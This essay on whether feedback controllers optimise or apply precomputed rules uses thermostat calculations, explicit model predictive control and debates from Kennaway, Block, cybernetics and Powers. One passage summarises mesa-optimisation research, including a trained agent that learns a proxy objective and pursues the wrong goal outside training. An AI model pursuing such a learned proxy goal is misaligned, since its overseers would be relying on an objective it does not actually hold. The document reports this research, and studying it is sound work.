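# Is a feedback controller an optimiser, or a lookup table computed in advance?

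## What a feedback controller does and what is in dispute

A feedback controller measures some quantity and acts on the measurement to hold that quantity near a chosen value. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room, a cruise control with the speed of a car, and the float in a toilet tank with the water level. Bechhoefer (2005), in *Feedback for physicists*, dates the first liquid-level regulators to more than two thousand years ago. By 1868, when James Clerk Maxwell published the first theoretical study of the governors that kept steam engines at a steady speed, England had more than 75,000 of them, according to the lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems*.

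Nobody in the dispute doubts that feedback controllers work, and the mathematics of the simple ones is in textbooks. People disagree about how to describe what the controllers do. A thermostat reliably brings about one outcome, say a room at 20 °C, so it is natural to describe it as pursuing that outcome. It is just as natural to say that only the engineer pursued the outcome, since the thermostat only applies a fixed rule that the engineer settled beforehand. The disagreement is usually about whether the word "optimise" applies to the device or only to whatever produced it.

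### One heated room

A simple example is a room that stores 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat for each degree of temperature and leaks 0.2 kilowatts (kW) for each degree it is warmer than the air outdoors. Treating a room as a single store with a single leak is a standard simplification, which Bechhoefer accepts for thermal systems as long as changes are slow. The room is the plant, the engineering term for the thing being controlled. The setpoint is the temperature wanted, 20 °C. The weather is a disturbance, meaning an outside influence on the controlled quantity, and the controller may be unable to sense it.

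Write T for the temperature indoors, A for the temperature of the air outdoors and P for the heater's power in kilowatts. With time in hours, the room obeys

2 × dT/dt = P − 0.2 × (T − A)

The temperature stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when the heater supplies exactly as much heat as the room loses. When it is 10 °C outdoors, holding the room at 20 °C takes 0.2 × (20 − 10) = 2 kW.

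Suppose someone does this sum and fixes the heater at 2 kW. This is open-loop control, because nothing measures the result. While it is 10 °C outdoors, the room stays at 20 °C. If the outdoor temperature then falls to 0 °C, the room leaks 4 kW but receives only 2 kW, so it begins to cool at one degree an hour. The cooling slows as the leak shrinks, and the temperature settles where the leak matches the heater. This happens when 2 = 0.2 × (T − 0), which gives T = 10 °C. Half the drop takes about seven hours, and after a day the room is within a degree of its new level.

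Now put a thermometer in the room and let the heater deliver 2 kW plus a further 1 kW for every degree by which the room falls short of 20 °C:

P = 2 + 1 × (20 − T)

This is closed-loop control, because the heater's action depends on a measurement of its own result. The shortfall 20 − T is the error, and the multiplier of 1 kW per degree is the gain. Engineers call this proportional control because the correction is proportional to the error. With 0 °C outdoors, the room settles where 2 + (20 − T) = 0.2 × T, so T is about 18.3 °C and the heater runs at about 3.7 kW.

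Bechhoefer derives the general result that a proportional loop shrinks the lasting effect of a disturbance by a factor of 1 + KG, where K is the controller's gain and G is the plant's. Here G is the number of degrees by which one extra kilowatt would eventually warm the room, which is 1/0.2 = 5. K is 1, so KG is 5, and the 10-degree fall that the fixed heater allowed becomes 10/6, or 1.67 degrees. The loop also responds six times faster.

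The room does not get back to 20 °C because at exactly that temperature this rule calls for only 2 kW, which is too little for the colder weather, and the heater gives more only if there is some error to multiply. A higher gain reduces the error. At 10 kW per degree the room would settle at 19.8 °C, and the University of Illinois notes show the remaining error vanishing as the gain goes to infinity. Real controllers cannot raise the gain that far, partly because, as Bechhoefer explains, a high gain also lets more of the sensor's noise through to the controlled quantity. The usual remedy is for the controller to keep a running total of past errors and also add heat in proportion to that total. The total keeps growing while the room is too cold, so the room can settle only at the setpoint. A quantity that a controller carries from one moment to the next, such as this total, is its state.

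The proportional heater does not measure the weather, open doors or the number of people in the house, yet it corrects for all of them. Suppose it is 10 °C outdoors and someone opens a window, doubling the leak to 0.4 kW per degree. The room cools to 15 °C with the fixed heater, but only to about 18.6 °C with the proportional one, with no change to its settings.

Feedforward means acting on a measured disturbance instead of on the controlled quantity. Bechhoefer gives the example of a heater that works from a thermometer outside the building. Suppose this heater delivers 0.2 × (20 − A) kW, where A is the outdoor temperature in °C. When A falls to 0 °C, the heater goes straight to 4 kW and the room stays at 20 °C, which is better than the proportional heater did. But if someone opens the window when A is 10 °C, the heater stays at 2 kW and the room falls to 15 °C, as it did with the fixed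 heater. Feedforward works well against disturbances that its designer foresaw and measured correctly. Bechhoefer recommends combining it with feedback because most disturbances are unknown.

### The rule and the list

The rule that turns sensor readings into actions is the control law, or, in the vocabulary of machine learning, the policy. For the proportional heater it is the one-line formula above. It could equally be a lookup table, a stored list of inputs with the output for each, which a device consults without calculating anything:

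| Thermometer reading (nearest degree) | Heater power |
|---|---|
| 16 °C | 6 kW |
| 17 °C | 5 kW |
| 18 °C | 4 kW |
| 19 °C | 3 kW |
| 20 °C | 2 kW |
| 21 °C | 1 kW |
| 22 °C or more | off |

A heater that used this list would do nearly what the formula does. In the cold weather, the room would hover around 18.5 °C, where the reading flips between 18 and 19. A list in tenths of a degree would bring the room closer to 18.3 °C.

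Every number in the right-hand column was there before anyone switched the heater on. Design time is the period in which someone or something produces the control law, and run time is the period in which the law operates. Much of the knowledge behind the law goes in at design time. The designer of this one had to know how fast the room leaks heat to arrive at 2 kW, and had to know that heaters warm rooms to get the sign of the rule right. With the sign reversed, the heater would give 1 kW less for each degree of shortfall, switch off entirely at 18 °C, and leave the room to drift down towards 0 °C.

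At run time the only new information is the thermometer reading. It is all that distinguishes a room at 18.3 °C from one at 10 °C, and nobody had it at design time. Someone who thinks the optimising was finished in advance will point to the right-hand column of the list, while someone who thinks it happens in the running loop will point to the reading that selects the row.

### How the question arose

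An early version of the argument was about models and rationality, and optimisation came into it only later. In *Without Models*, published on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, Kennaway (2009) argued that a thermostat controls temperature without a model of the room, knowledge of the disturbances or prediction. By a model he meant signals inside the device that relate to one another as the corresponding properties of the world do. He said that the designer, not the thermostat, has such a model. Some readers replied that a device that follows a rational designer's conclusions is indirectly rational, but Kennaway denied this.

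Ten years later, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) raised a higher-stakes version of the question in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked when a trained neural network is itself an optimiser. The training process is an optimiser, since it searches for settings of the network's internal weights that score well. The trained network may only carry out what training found, as the heater carries out its list. Or it may run its own search towards its own objective, in which case they call it a mesa-optimiser.

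The distinction matters to them because the two objectives can differ. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. If it has learned the objective of reaching red things, it will score perfectly in training, but in a maze with blue doors it will navigate competently to the wrong objects.

Asking which trained systems are optimisers requires a definition. Demski (2019) soon objected, in *Selection vs Control*, that theirs excludes thermostats and everything like them, including living plants and probably guided missiles. Some of these systems are much more powerful than a thermostat.

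### What people mean by "optimisation"

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behaviour. Their example of a non-optimiser is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but runs no algorithm. The person who designed the cap is the optimiser, because they searched through possible designs for one that would hold water.

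Suppose a second heater contains a simulation of the room. Every minute it tries every power setting in the simulation, scores the predicted results and uses the setting with the best score. If that setting always equalled the number of kilowatts given by the formula 2 + (20 − T), the room's temperature would follow exactly the same course with either heater, but only the heater with the simulation would be an optimiser in this sense.

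The criterion is clear, but Hubinger and colleagues are more tentative about what follows from it than later users of the term sometimes are. They worry about a system that pushes steadily towards a coherent and unsafe objective. They assume that internal search is enough structure to expect this behaviour, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

An older meaning of optimisation is based on the outcome. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed ranking all possible outcomes by preference, counting those at least as good as the one that occurred, and dividing by the total number. A smaller fraction indicates stronger optimisation. The base-two logarithm of the inverted fraction expresses this strength in bits, so a one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits.

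The heaters can be scored too. If the heater's maximum is 8 kW and it is 0 °C outdoors, a power setting chosen at random between zero and the maximum would leave the room somewhere between 0 and 40 °C, with every temperature equally likely. The proportional heater's 18.3 °C is 1.67 degrees from the setpoint. One-twelfth of the range is at least that close, so it scores about 3.6 bits. The fixed heater's 10 °C scores 1 bit, because half the range is at least as close to the setpoint.

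If the maximum is raised to 16 kW, so that blind settings give temperatures up to 80 °C, both scores rise by one bit, although the room ends up at the same temperatures as before. The score therefore depends on a set of alternatives that somebody has to choose. The calculation also doesn't settle whether the 3.6 bits came earlier, from the engineer who wrote the rule, or later, from the loop that applied it.

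The LessWrong wiki entry *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, adds the idea that optimisation is a viewpoint, useful wherever an outcome is easier to predict by supposing that something steered it to a target. It is far easier to predict that Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game than to predict his next move. But for a ball rolling down a rough mountain, following the local slope shows which pit it will end up in, while assuming that it is making for the bottom gives the wrong answer.

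The heated room falls somewhere between these. It settles at 18.3 °C, which a person who knows the rule and the leak can predict. A person who knows only that the heater is "for" 20 °C will predict 20 °C with little effort and be wrong by less than two degrees, so the heater does passably on the viewpoint test. But the same entry also says that optimisation processes reach their improbable states by *searching* for actions and plans. The heater does not search for anything, so the entry can support either answer.

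Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system without requiring a search or a score. Under this definition, the system tends to move to a small set of target states from any of a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess to reduce an error. If someone overwrites the guess with an arbitrary number while the program is running, it still arrives at the square root of two. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

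A ball in a smooth valley also counts as an optimising system, though a weak one, because it rolls to the bottom from any starting point in the valley. The bottle cap does not, because water that has escaped the bottle does not tend to go back in. Flint applies the term to whole systems, so the candidate here would be the room together with its heater. He does not expect that we can always identify a separate part that does the optimising.

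Nobody has resolved these differences in usage. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a reference page by a research group that works on the theory of agents, says that researchers don't agree on what optimisation is, either formally or intuitively. The group itself uses "optimizing system" for any system whose states move up some ordering, and "optimizer" for a particular region within the system to which that movement can be attributed, if there is one.

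These meanings have led to three views of the heater. On the precomputation view, the optimising ended at design time, when someone arrived at the 2 kW and the 1 kW per degree, and the running loop only carries out the result. On the goal-seeking view, the loop itself pursues 20 °C while it runs, because its measuring and correcting bring the room back after disturbances that nobody listed in advance. On the dependence view, the answer depends on the definition and on whether the system is taken to be the heater alone, the heater and its room, or the heater, room and engineer together. Demski comes closest to the dependence view, and declines to name any one distinction as the correct one.

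## The case that the optimisation was finished at design time

Most of the possible rules for running a heater are bad ones. A gain with the wrong sign lets the room go cold, and a gain close to zero does little more than the fixed heater did. A working thermostat has one of the few good rules, and people who hold the precomputation view ask how it came to have it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

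1. To optimise is to compare alternatives by some standard and settle on a good one.
2. Something did this when it produced the control law. An engineer worked out the gain, or natural selection removed the animals with worse reflexes, or a training algorithm adjusted a network's weights.
3. The running controller compares no alternatives. It takes a reading and applies the law.
4. So the optimising was over before anyone switched the controller on, and the loop only carries out the result.

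Anyone who prefers Flint's definition of an optimising system will reject step 1, since that definition doesn't require comparing alternatives. Step 2 is a claim about history and may not be true of every working controller. Step 3 is the easiest to check because it is about what happens inside the device.

### The exchange of 2009

Readers of Kennaway's *Without Models* put forward much of this argument when they disputed his claim that thermostats and cruise controls steer the world towards a narrow set of outcomes by "entirely arational means". One reader first imagined a person who understands a situation giving instructions to someone who doesn't, and who succeeds by following them blindly. The instructor's reasoning contributed to the follower's success. The reader then supposed that the instructions were a few simple rules that work in a broad range of situations, and finally replaced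 the follower with a machine that obeys the same rules. The reader thought that the reasoning still mattered in the machine's case, and called the machine "indirectly rational".

Another reader made a similar point from engineering practice. An adaptive controller combines a simple inner controller with a mechanism that compares the plant's behaviour with a model and retunes the inner controller during operation. An ordinary controller has no such mechanism, so an engineer tunes it once, during installation. If this is right, both kinds of controller owe their success to tuning, and they differ in when the tuning stops.

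Kennaway replied that once somebody has built and installed the device, its operation is "screened off" from the process that produced it. In probability theory, this means that if a cause affects a result only through an intermediate step, someone who knows everything relevant about that step learns nothing more about the result by knowing the cause. Suppose two heaters use the same formula, which an engineer calculated for one and guessed for the other. The two rooms will behave identically, and knowing where each heater's formula came from won't help anyone predict either. Kennaway compared this with evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but an animal's reflexes don't work by calculating how many offspring it will leave.

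The first reader replied that, by the same argument, a rational person succeeds only by acting and the thinking behind the actions is irrelevant, because the same movements would have succeeded whatever the reason for them. Something has to choose the actions if they are to be *systematically* good. A rational person in a familiar situation often repeats what worked before without thinking it through again. The reader called this executing a "cached result" and considered it rational even though the thinking happened much earlier. The thermostat's success depends on past reasoning in the same way.

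After a third participant suggested that the reader and Kennaway disagreed only about a word, the reader restated the position without it. Controllers have properties that match their environments, and some process had to turn evidence into that match. This is why the controllers we come across tend to work, although most possible controllers would not. Kennaway did not dispute this as history, but objected that it does not explain the mechanism. "Reproductive fitness" may explain why mammals can regulate their temperature, but a biologist who wants to know how they do it has to study the mammal. He added that designers have sometimes been wrong about how their own inventions work.

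The two positions are mostly compatible because they explain different things. The formula, the leak and the weather are enough to explain why the proportional heater's room settles at 18.3 °C, but explaining why the formula has a sensible gain with the right sign requires the engineer.

Screening off is also a weaker objection to the precomputation view than it may seem. If the designer's reasoning is no part of how the device operates, then the device is not doing that reasoning as it runs, which is close to what step 3 asserts. Kennaway's point counts against crediting the thermostat with its designer's rationality, which the precomputation view does not do. He disagrees with the view on a different point, since he described the designer and the controller as both being "goal-seeking entities", with overlapping goals and different ways of pursuing them.

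The comparison with a cached result is exact only for the fixed heater, which stores an action, just as a person who repeats an old action does. The proportional heater stores a rule, which gives different actions for readings that nobody had taken when the engineer wrote it. If the optimisation was finished at design time, the design work must have covered all those readings, which is a stronger claim than that someone once worked out what to do.

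Kennaway also gave examples of how little goes on inside a controller. In one, a thermostat turns the heating on at 20 °C and off at 21 °C on a day when it is 10 °C outdoors. Someone puts a candle nearby, which keeps the thermostat 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The thermostat still cycles between 20 and 21 °C, and the room cools to between 15 and 16 °C. The designer assumed that the thermostat would be as warm as the room, and nothing in the device can revise that assumption.

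His other example was a simulated six-legged robot he had programmed with 44 proportional controllers. People who saw it go round the side of a hill to reach food tended to think it had planned the route. The program contained no planning and no information about the terrain ahead.

### Block's conversation machine and the bottle cap

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block took the idea of working everything out beforehand to an extreme. He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible. Whenever the person types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything the two have typed so far, and prints the next line. The machine would pass for an intelligent conversationalist, but Block argued that all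 the intelligence it showed would be its programmers'.

Nobody could build this machine, because the list would be far too long. Block needed it only to be possible in principle, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence is just the ability to produce sensible replies. The corresponding machine for a heater is easy to build, because its list has seven rows and the engineer chose the action for each. If the conversation machine deserves no credit for its replies, it would be odd to credit the heater for choosing 4 kW.

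Block objected to how the conversation machine arrives at its replies, not to the fact that it had makers. A machine that reasoned its way to its replies would have makers too, and it might well be intelligent. His argument therefore applies only to controllers that arrive at their actions in a similar way. It is also about intelligence, not optimisation. Natural selection optimises organisms, as most people use the word, without being intelligent, so someone could accept Block's argument and still think that an unintelligent heater optimises the temperature.

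The bottle cap example avoids this difficulty because it is about optimisation itself. Hubinger and colleagues took it from Daniel Filan's essay *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018). A test based only on results would count the cap as a strong optimiser, although its designer did all the optimising.

On the precomputation view, the heater is a bottle cap with seven settings. The obvious objection is that a bottle cap has no sensor and doesn't tighten itself when it works loose, whereas the heater responds when the room cools. Defenders of the view must therefore hold that selecting a setting by measurement is still not optimising if somebody decided beforehand which setting goes with which measurement. Some examples from control theory show exactly what was decided beforehand.

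### A calculation that ends in one number

Let x be the distance of some quantity from its setpoint, and let u be the correction that a controller makes in one step. The plant is as simple as possible:

next x = x + u

Being away from the setpoint is bad, and corrections use fuel, so each step carries a penalty of x² + u². The problem is to find the rule for choosing u that minimises the total penalty over all future steps, whatever the starting value of x.

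The standard method works backwards from the end. If only one step remains, a correction uses fuel and brings no benefit, since the total doesn't include the deviation that follows. The best u is therefore zero, and the step adds x² to the total, or p × x² with p = 1.

Now suppose there is one more step before that. The controller pays x² + u² at once and then faces a cost of p × (x + u)². To find the best u, take the slope of the sum with respect to u and set it to zero. This gives

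u = −(p / (1 + p)) × x

and putting that u back into the sum gives a cost of the same form as before, with a new value of p:

new p = 1 + p / (1 + p)

This is a simple case of the Riccati equation, which engineers use to design controllers of this kind. Starting from p = 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.6, then 1.615, and after a few more rounds it settles at 1.618. The gain p / (1 + p) is then 0.618, so the best rule for an indefinitely long run is u = −0.618 × x.

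Other gains also bring x to zero, but at a higher price. If x starts at 10, the total costs are:

| Gain | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 213.7 |
| 0.5 | 166.7 |
| 0.618 | 161.8 |
| 1 | 200.0 |

A gain of 1 removes the whole deviation in one step but uses too much fuel. Lowering the gain to 0.3 saves fuel, but the deviation lasts longer.

This seems to be a very clear case of finished optimisation. The sequence 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 doesn't depend on x, so the designer can complete it without any measurements. At run time the controller does only one multiplication. If it repeated the entire calculation before every step, it would get 0.618 every time.

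The calculation also covers disturbances. Suppose unpredictable pushes that average zero also move x at each step. The total cost now grows without limit, but the rule that minimises the average cost per step still has a gain of 0.618. One participant in the 2009 discussion made the point more generally, saying that for a linear plant with squared costs and noise that follows a bell curve, an ideal reasoner who updated on all the evidence would take the same actions as the best linear controller and have no use for any information beyond what that controller already had.

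The same participant pointed out that the ideal reasoner in the proof is certain of how the plant behaves and gives no weight to the possibility that it might change. If the plant does change, 0.618 may be badly wrong. Suppose a repair makes the actuator four times as strong, so that a correction of u now moves x by 4u. The controller still multiplies by 0.618, so each step turns x into x − 4 × 0.618 × x, or about −1.47 × x. The deviation changes sign and grows by 47% at every step.

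A controller that solved the Riccati equation afresh at every step would fail in the same way, because it would start from the same mistaken model of the plant and arrive at 0.618 again. This failure is therefore a sign that the controller doesn't learn, but it doesn't prove that no optimising goes on at run time. Whether it optimises then depends on how it produces its answers.

### Replacing a solver with a table

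One gain is no longer enough when the controller's actions have limits, as they do in practice. A heater, for example, can't remove heat or exceed its maximum output. The usual approach is model predictive control (MPC). At each step, the controller uses a model of the plant to search for the best series of actions over some period ahead. It carries out the first action, takes a new measurement and searches again. This meets even a strict definition of optimising at run time, because the controller compares possible plans by scoring them with an explicit cost function.

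The smallest example looks only one step ahead. The controller has to choose u between −1 and 1 so as to minimise

(x + u)² + u²

A solver might minimise the cost by starting from u = 0 and repeatedly moving u a little way down the slope of the cost, stopping at the limit if a step would go past it. The slope is 2x + 4u. If the solver moves by an eighth of the slope each time, then for x = 1 its successive guesses are 0, −0.25, −0.375, −0.4375 and so on towards −0.5. For x = 3 they are 0, −0.75 and −1, which is the limit.

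But someone can also solve the problem once for every x. The slope is zero when u = −x/2, and this value is within the limits as long as x is between −2 and 2. Outside that range the best permitted action is the nearer limit, because the cost rises steadily on either side of its lowest point. The complete solution is therefore:

| Measured x | Action u |
|---|---|
| below −2 | +1 |
| from −2 to 2 | −x/2 |
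| above 2 | −1 |

A controller with this table takes x from 5 through 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A controller that runs the solver to completion at every step produces the same sequence.

Bemporad, Morari and colleagues showed in *The Explicit Linear Quadratic Regulator for Constrained Systems* (2002) that the same holds for every plant with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost like the one in this example, and linear limits on the actions and states. The MPC solution divides the possible states into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region a linear formula, possibly with a constant added, gives the best action. A designer can compute the regions and formulas ahead of time. The device then only has to find the region that contains the current state and apply its formula. Engineers call this explicit MPC.

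The middle row of the table holds a formula instead of a number, so it isn't strictly a lookup table. But if the sensor reads to the nearest tenth, the designer could replace the formula with 41 numbers without changing the controller's behaviour.

### Coffey's buildings

Control problems in large buildings are less tidy than this one. Coffey (2011), in *Using Building Simulation and Optimization to Calculate Lookup Tables for Control*, tried replacing the solver with a table in the supervisory control of buildings, which means choosing the setpoints for the heating, cooling and shading equipment. Supervisory controllers usually follow decision trees, which might, for example, give the setpoint for a particular time of day and outdoor temperature. The rules come from standard sets or, for unusual buildings, from the designers' judgement.

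Coffey had doubts about relying on judgement alone, partly because of a study by Ackerly and Brager (2011) of buildings that use red and green lights to signal when occupants can open the windows. The buildings' systems were very similar, but their control strategies varied widely. If the optimising happens before the controller is switched on, as the precomputation view holds, some of these designers presumably did it better than others.

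MPC was an alternative that was well established in other fields but had not become common practice in buildings. Coffey put this down partly to the simulators that building engineers use. These are detailed and are used during design, when it hardly matters if simulating a year takes minutes or even hours. A controller that optimised at run time with such a simulator would have to run it many times before each decision.

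So Coffey moved the optimisation to design time. The method begins with a grid of conditions the building might meet, such as combinations of outdoor temperature, sunshine and heat stored in the building. For each point on the grid, an optimisation program uses the simulator to search for the best setpoints and stores them in a table. When the building is running, the controller looks up the stored points nearest to the current conditions and interpolates linearly between them.

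Interpolation makes the table an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the grid spacing. If the designer of the small example above stored the best action only for x = −3, 0 and 3, then at x = 2 the controller would interpolate between 0 and −1 and apply −0.67, where the solver would apply −1. The cost would be 2.22 instead of 2, or 11% more. With stored points at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 there would be no error, because the rule bends only at −2 and 2. In a real building nobody knows beforehand where the bends are, and Coffey examined, among other things, how the spacing affected performance.

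The dissertation tests the method in five case studies. Three are simplified: a façade with adjustable shading and natural ventilation, a massive floor slab that the building cools ahead of time, and a plant that generates both heat and electricity. The other two are more detailed, and cover the chilled-water system of the University of California's Merced campus and the joint control of window blinds and air conditioning. Coffey reports that the tables performed well relative to MPC with a run-time solver. The method was feasible for problems that can be reduced to about five or six condition variables. With ten grid values for each variable, five variables require 100,000 optimisations and six require a million.

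These comparisons come from simulated years, so they are evidence of how well a table can replace a solver when the building behaves as the model describes. This is the relevant comparison for the argument about precomputation. It shows that a table can replace a solver beyond textbook problems with neat solutions, at least while the number of conditions stays small.

A controller can do part of its optimisation before the system starts and the rest at run time, as the Merced study shows. Coffey split the problem in two. A precomputed table answered the subproblem, and a solver handled the main problem online, using the table as it ran.

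Coffey thought the method's greatest benefit was probably the feedback it gives designers, more than its ease of implementation. Designers can look at the best setpoints for a hot or sunny day and change the building's design accordingly. They can do this only because the setpoints are computed before the building exists. Coffey also describes an interface for a table controller with a human operator in the loop. An operator who simply applied the table's entries would be the obedient person from the first stage of the 2009 argument, following instructions that somebody else had optimised.

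### Two boxes

The solver and the three-row table from the small example could be put in two identical boxes, each with a wire for x and a wire for u. If the solver is fast enough, no one could tell which box is which from a record of their inputs and outputs. Optimal behaviour therefore doesn't require a search at run time, and it is a mistake to infer a search from good behaviour alone.

This supports the precomputation view of the table. It also rules out a careless version of that view, on which a device can't be optimising if its designer fixed all its responses in advance. The solver's designer chose its model, cost function and procedure, and those choices fixed its answer to every possible x as firmly as the table does. If that disqualified a device, no deterministic computer program could optimise anything. The argument has to rest on what the device does between receiving x and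 producing u (step 3), not on where the device's contents came from.

Someone with the opposing view can also start from the two boxes. The solver plainly optimises, and the table has the same effect on the plant from every starting point and after every disturbance. So if a device's effects determine whether it optimises, the table optimises too. The equivalence alone doesn't show which conclusion is right, because the first depends on defining optimising as a kind of procedure and the second on defining it as a kind of effect.

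## The case that a feedback loop pursues a goal as it runs

The case for calling a feedback loop goal-seeking grew out of wartime work on gunnery. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. They then wrote a short paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), in which they argued that some machines are "intrinsically purposeful", whatever anyone uses them for.

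### The torpedo and the gun

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation with some other object or event. It reserves "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, where the remaining distance from the goal governs what the object does next. Feedback works without a future event causing a present one, so it avoids the apparent problem that gave teleology a bad name. A homing torpedo turns because of where the ship is now, relative to the torpedo's course.

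People use guns for definite purposes, but reaching a goal is no part of how a gun works. A clock doesn't pursue a goal either, since its hands move in an orderly way but not towards any final condition. The gun and the torpedo both had designers with a purpose in mind, but the torpedo, unlike a shell, changes course after firing if the ship does.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which a snake strikes at a frog too fast for anything it sees during the strike to alter the movement. They count this as purposeful but not teleological, because all the signals from the goal came before the strike began. A defender of the precomputation view could describe a thermostat as a long series of such strikes, each fixed by the reading just before it. But this description leaves out that every reading after the first depends partly on the effects of earlier strikes.

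The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly everything in the paper. His *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) pointed out that the paper's definition of behaviour, which covers any change in an object relative to its surroundings, would apply to a static object with other things moving around it. He also noted that the paper defines a goal using the word "correlation" without defining that word. His most important objection was that it is hard to say which result of a machine's working is its goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes; a torpedo, for example, uses up fuel and makes a noise as reliably as it approaches ships.

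Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls replaced the driver. Gary Cziko quotes the passage at the start of *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of his book *The Things We Do*.

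The difference between the cars matters very little to the man who has to get out of the way, since he should expect either one to follow him round a corner. But this doesn't answer Taylor's objection, because we know the car's goal only from being told it in the example. Taylor tied purpose to belief and desire, and on that account no thermostat has a purpose. The dispute about optimising doesn't require belief or desire, but it does require some way to identify a device's goal without asking its designer.

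### Finding out what a device controls

The main claim of Powers's *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) was that control systems control their inputs, not their outputs. An organism has an internal reference value for something it perceives, and varies its actions as needed to keep the perception at that value. Powers therefore proposed finding out what a system controls by disturbing a variable and checking whether the system's actions cancel the effect.

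In his simplest experiment, a person used a control stick to try to keep a bar of light on a screen level with a row of dots. A computer set the bar's height by adding the stick's position to a slowly changing random disturbance, which the person couldn't see. Practised subjects kept the bar level to within about 2% of full scale, and their hand movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance. The movements' correlation with the disturbance was usually above 0.99, while their correlation with the bar's position was usually below 0.1.

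A harder version had four bars, each with its own random disturbance, and a stick that moved all four at once, two in one direction and two in the other. The person picked one bar and held it steady. Powers calculated how much each bar would vary if the stick and the disturbance contributed to its position independently. The chosen bar varied far less than this. Powers then checked that the person had to see the bar to control it. When he covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, the person could no longer control it, while covering the others had no effect.

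The same test applies to the heated room. When the weather turns colder, the proportional heater cancels most of the effect on the room and the feedforward heater cancels all of it, so both pass the first step. They differ at the cardboard step, because only the proportional heater has a room thermometer, and wrapping it in insulation would ruin the heater's control.

Kennaway's thermostat was beside a candle, so its sensor stayed warm while the room went cold. By Powers's test, the thermostat controls the temperature at its own sensor, although its designer wanted a warm room. An observer could discover what it controls without knowing what anybody wanted, which is a good answer to Taylor. This result is also a reason not to equate the device's goal with the designer's.

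However, Powers would not have equated a thermostat with an organism. He pointed out that a person sets an artificial controller's reference value from outside, whereas internal processes set an organism's. In the experiments, the subjects could decide to hold the bar somewhere else, and did so when asked.

### What the stored rule leaves out

Powers (1993), in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, complained that behavioural scientists tend to read the standard diagram of a control loop as a stimulus-response device with a feedback loop added. The precomputation view treats the thermostat in much the same way, as a lookup table with a feedback loop added.

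Suppose an observer records the outdoor temperature and the heater's power over a winter. With the proportional heater, power rises by 0.17 kW for each degree the weather gets colder. Making the heater's gain ten times higher raises this only to 0.20 kW. The figure stays close to 0.2 because the house leaks 0.2 kW of heat per degree. If someone then leaves a window open and the leak rises to 0.3, the figure for the high-gain heater becomes 0.29, although nothing in the heater has changed.

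So the observer could write a table of heater power for each outdoor temperature, but the table would mostly describe the house. Powers called this the behavioural illusion. He demonstrated it by changing how the stick affected the bar. His subjects' movements changed to match, often without their noticing any difference.

Defenders of precomputation can accept all of this, because the table they have in mind goes from room temperature to heater power, and that one is inside the device. But the stored table doesn't determine the result by itself either. Suppose it is 0 °C outdoors, and the proportional heater, with its maximum of 8 kW, reads the thermometer once, sets its power and waits for the room to settle before reading again. If the room starts at 18 °C, the rule gives 4 kW and the room settles at 20 °C. The next reading gives 2 kW, so the room falls to 10 °C. The rule then gives 12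 kW, but the heater can deliver only 8, which takes the room to 40 °C. After that, the room swings between 0 and 40 °C forever.

The same rule holds the room at 18.3 °C when the heater reads the thermometer continuously, because each small change in temperature alters the power before the temperature has moved far. Powers showed that, in general, a loop that acts in separate steps, with each response taking full effect before the next, settles only if the magnitude of its loop gain is less than 1. The heater's loop gain is 5, so it would not settle if it acted that way. The designer may have chosen the timing along with the rule, so this doesn't prove that the optimising happens at run time, but it does show that a list of responses doesn't fully describe what the designer made.

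### Byrnes on feedback and the brain

Powers wanted a revolution in psychology based on a single principle, the control of input. In an earlier book, *The Control of Perception*, he claimed to have found a mechanism capable of inner purposes "in the full humanistic sense". The revolution has not happened, and *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, asked whether a later book in this tradition offered a scientific revolution or was trying to build a cult-like allegiance to a hollow idea.

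Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and the safety of brain-like AI, has a more detailed complaint. He was responding to *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series of blog posts that explains much of psychology by feedback loops, each with its own setpoint and error signal. He thinks feedback control in the brain is real and important, but that the series oversells it. He doubts that there is a grand unified theory of the brain, just as no single theory of the body covers both shoulder joints and kidneys.

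One of Byrnes's examples is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that is heavily involved in hunger. A hormone from the empty stomach excites them, while others from the full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. Their outputs affect pain tolerance and heat production, and probably the feeling of hunger. Byrnes says that this is certainly feedback control, but that it only loosely has a setpoint, a comparator or an error signal. He points to researchers who prefer the term "settling points".

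This is a problem for a theory that needs a stored reference value for everything an organism regulates. It is less of a problem for the claim that loops seek goals, though it makes the goal harder to state. The proportional heater also has a settling point that isn't stored anywhere, which is 18.3 °C for its room in cold weather.

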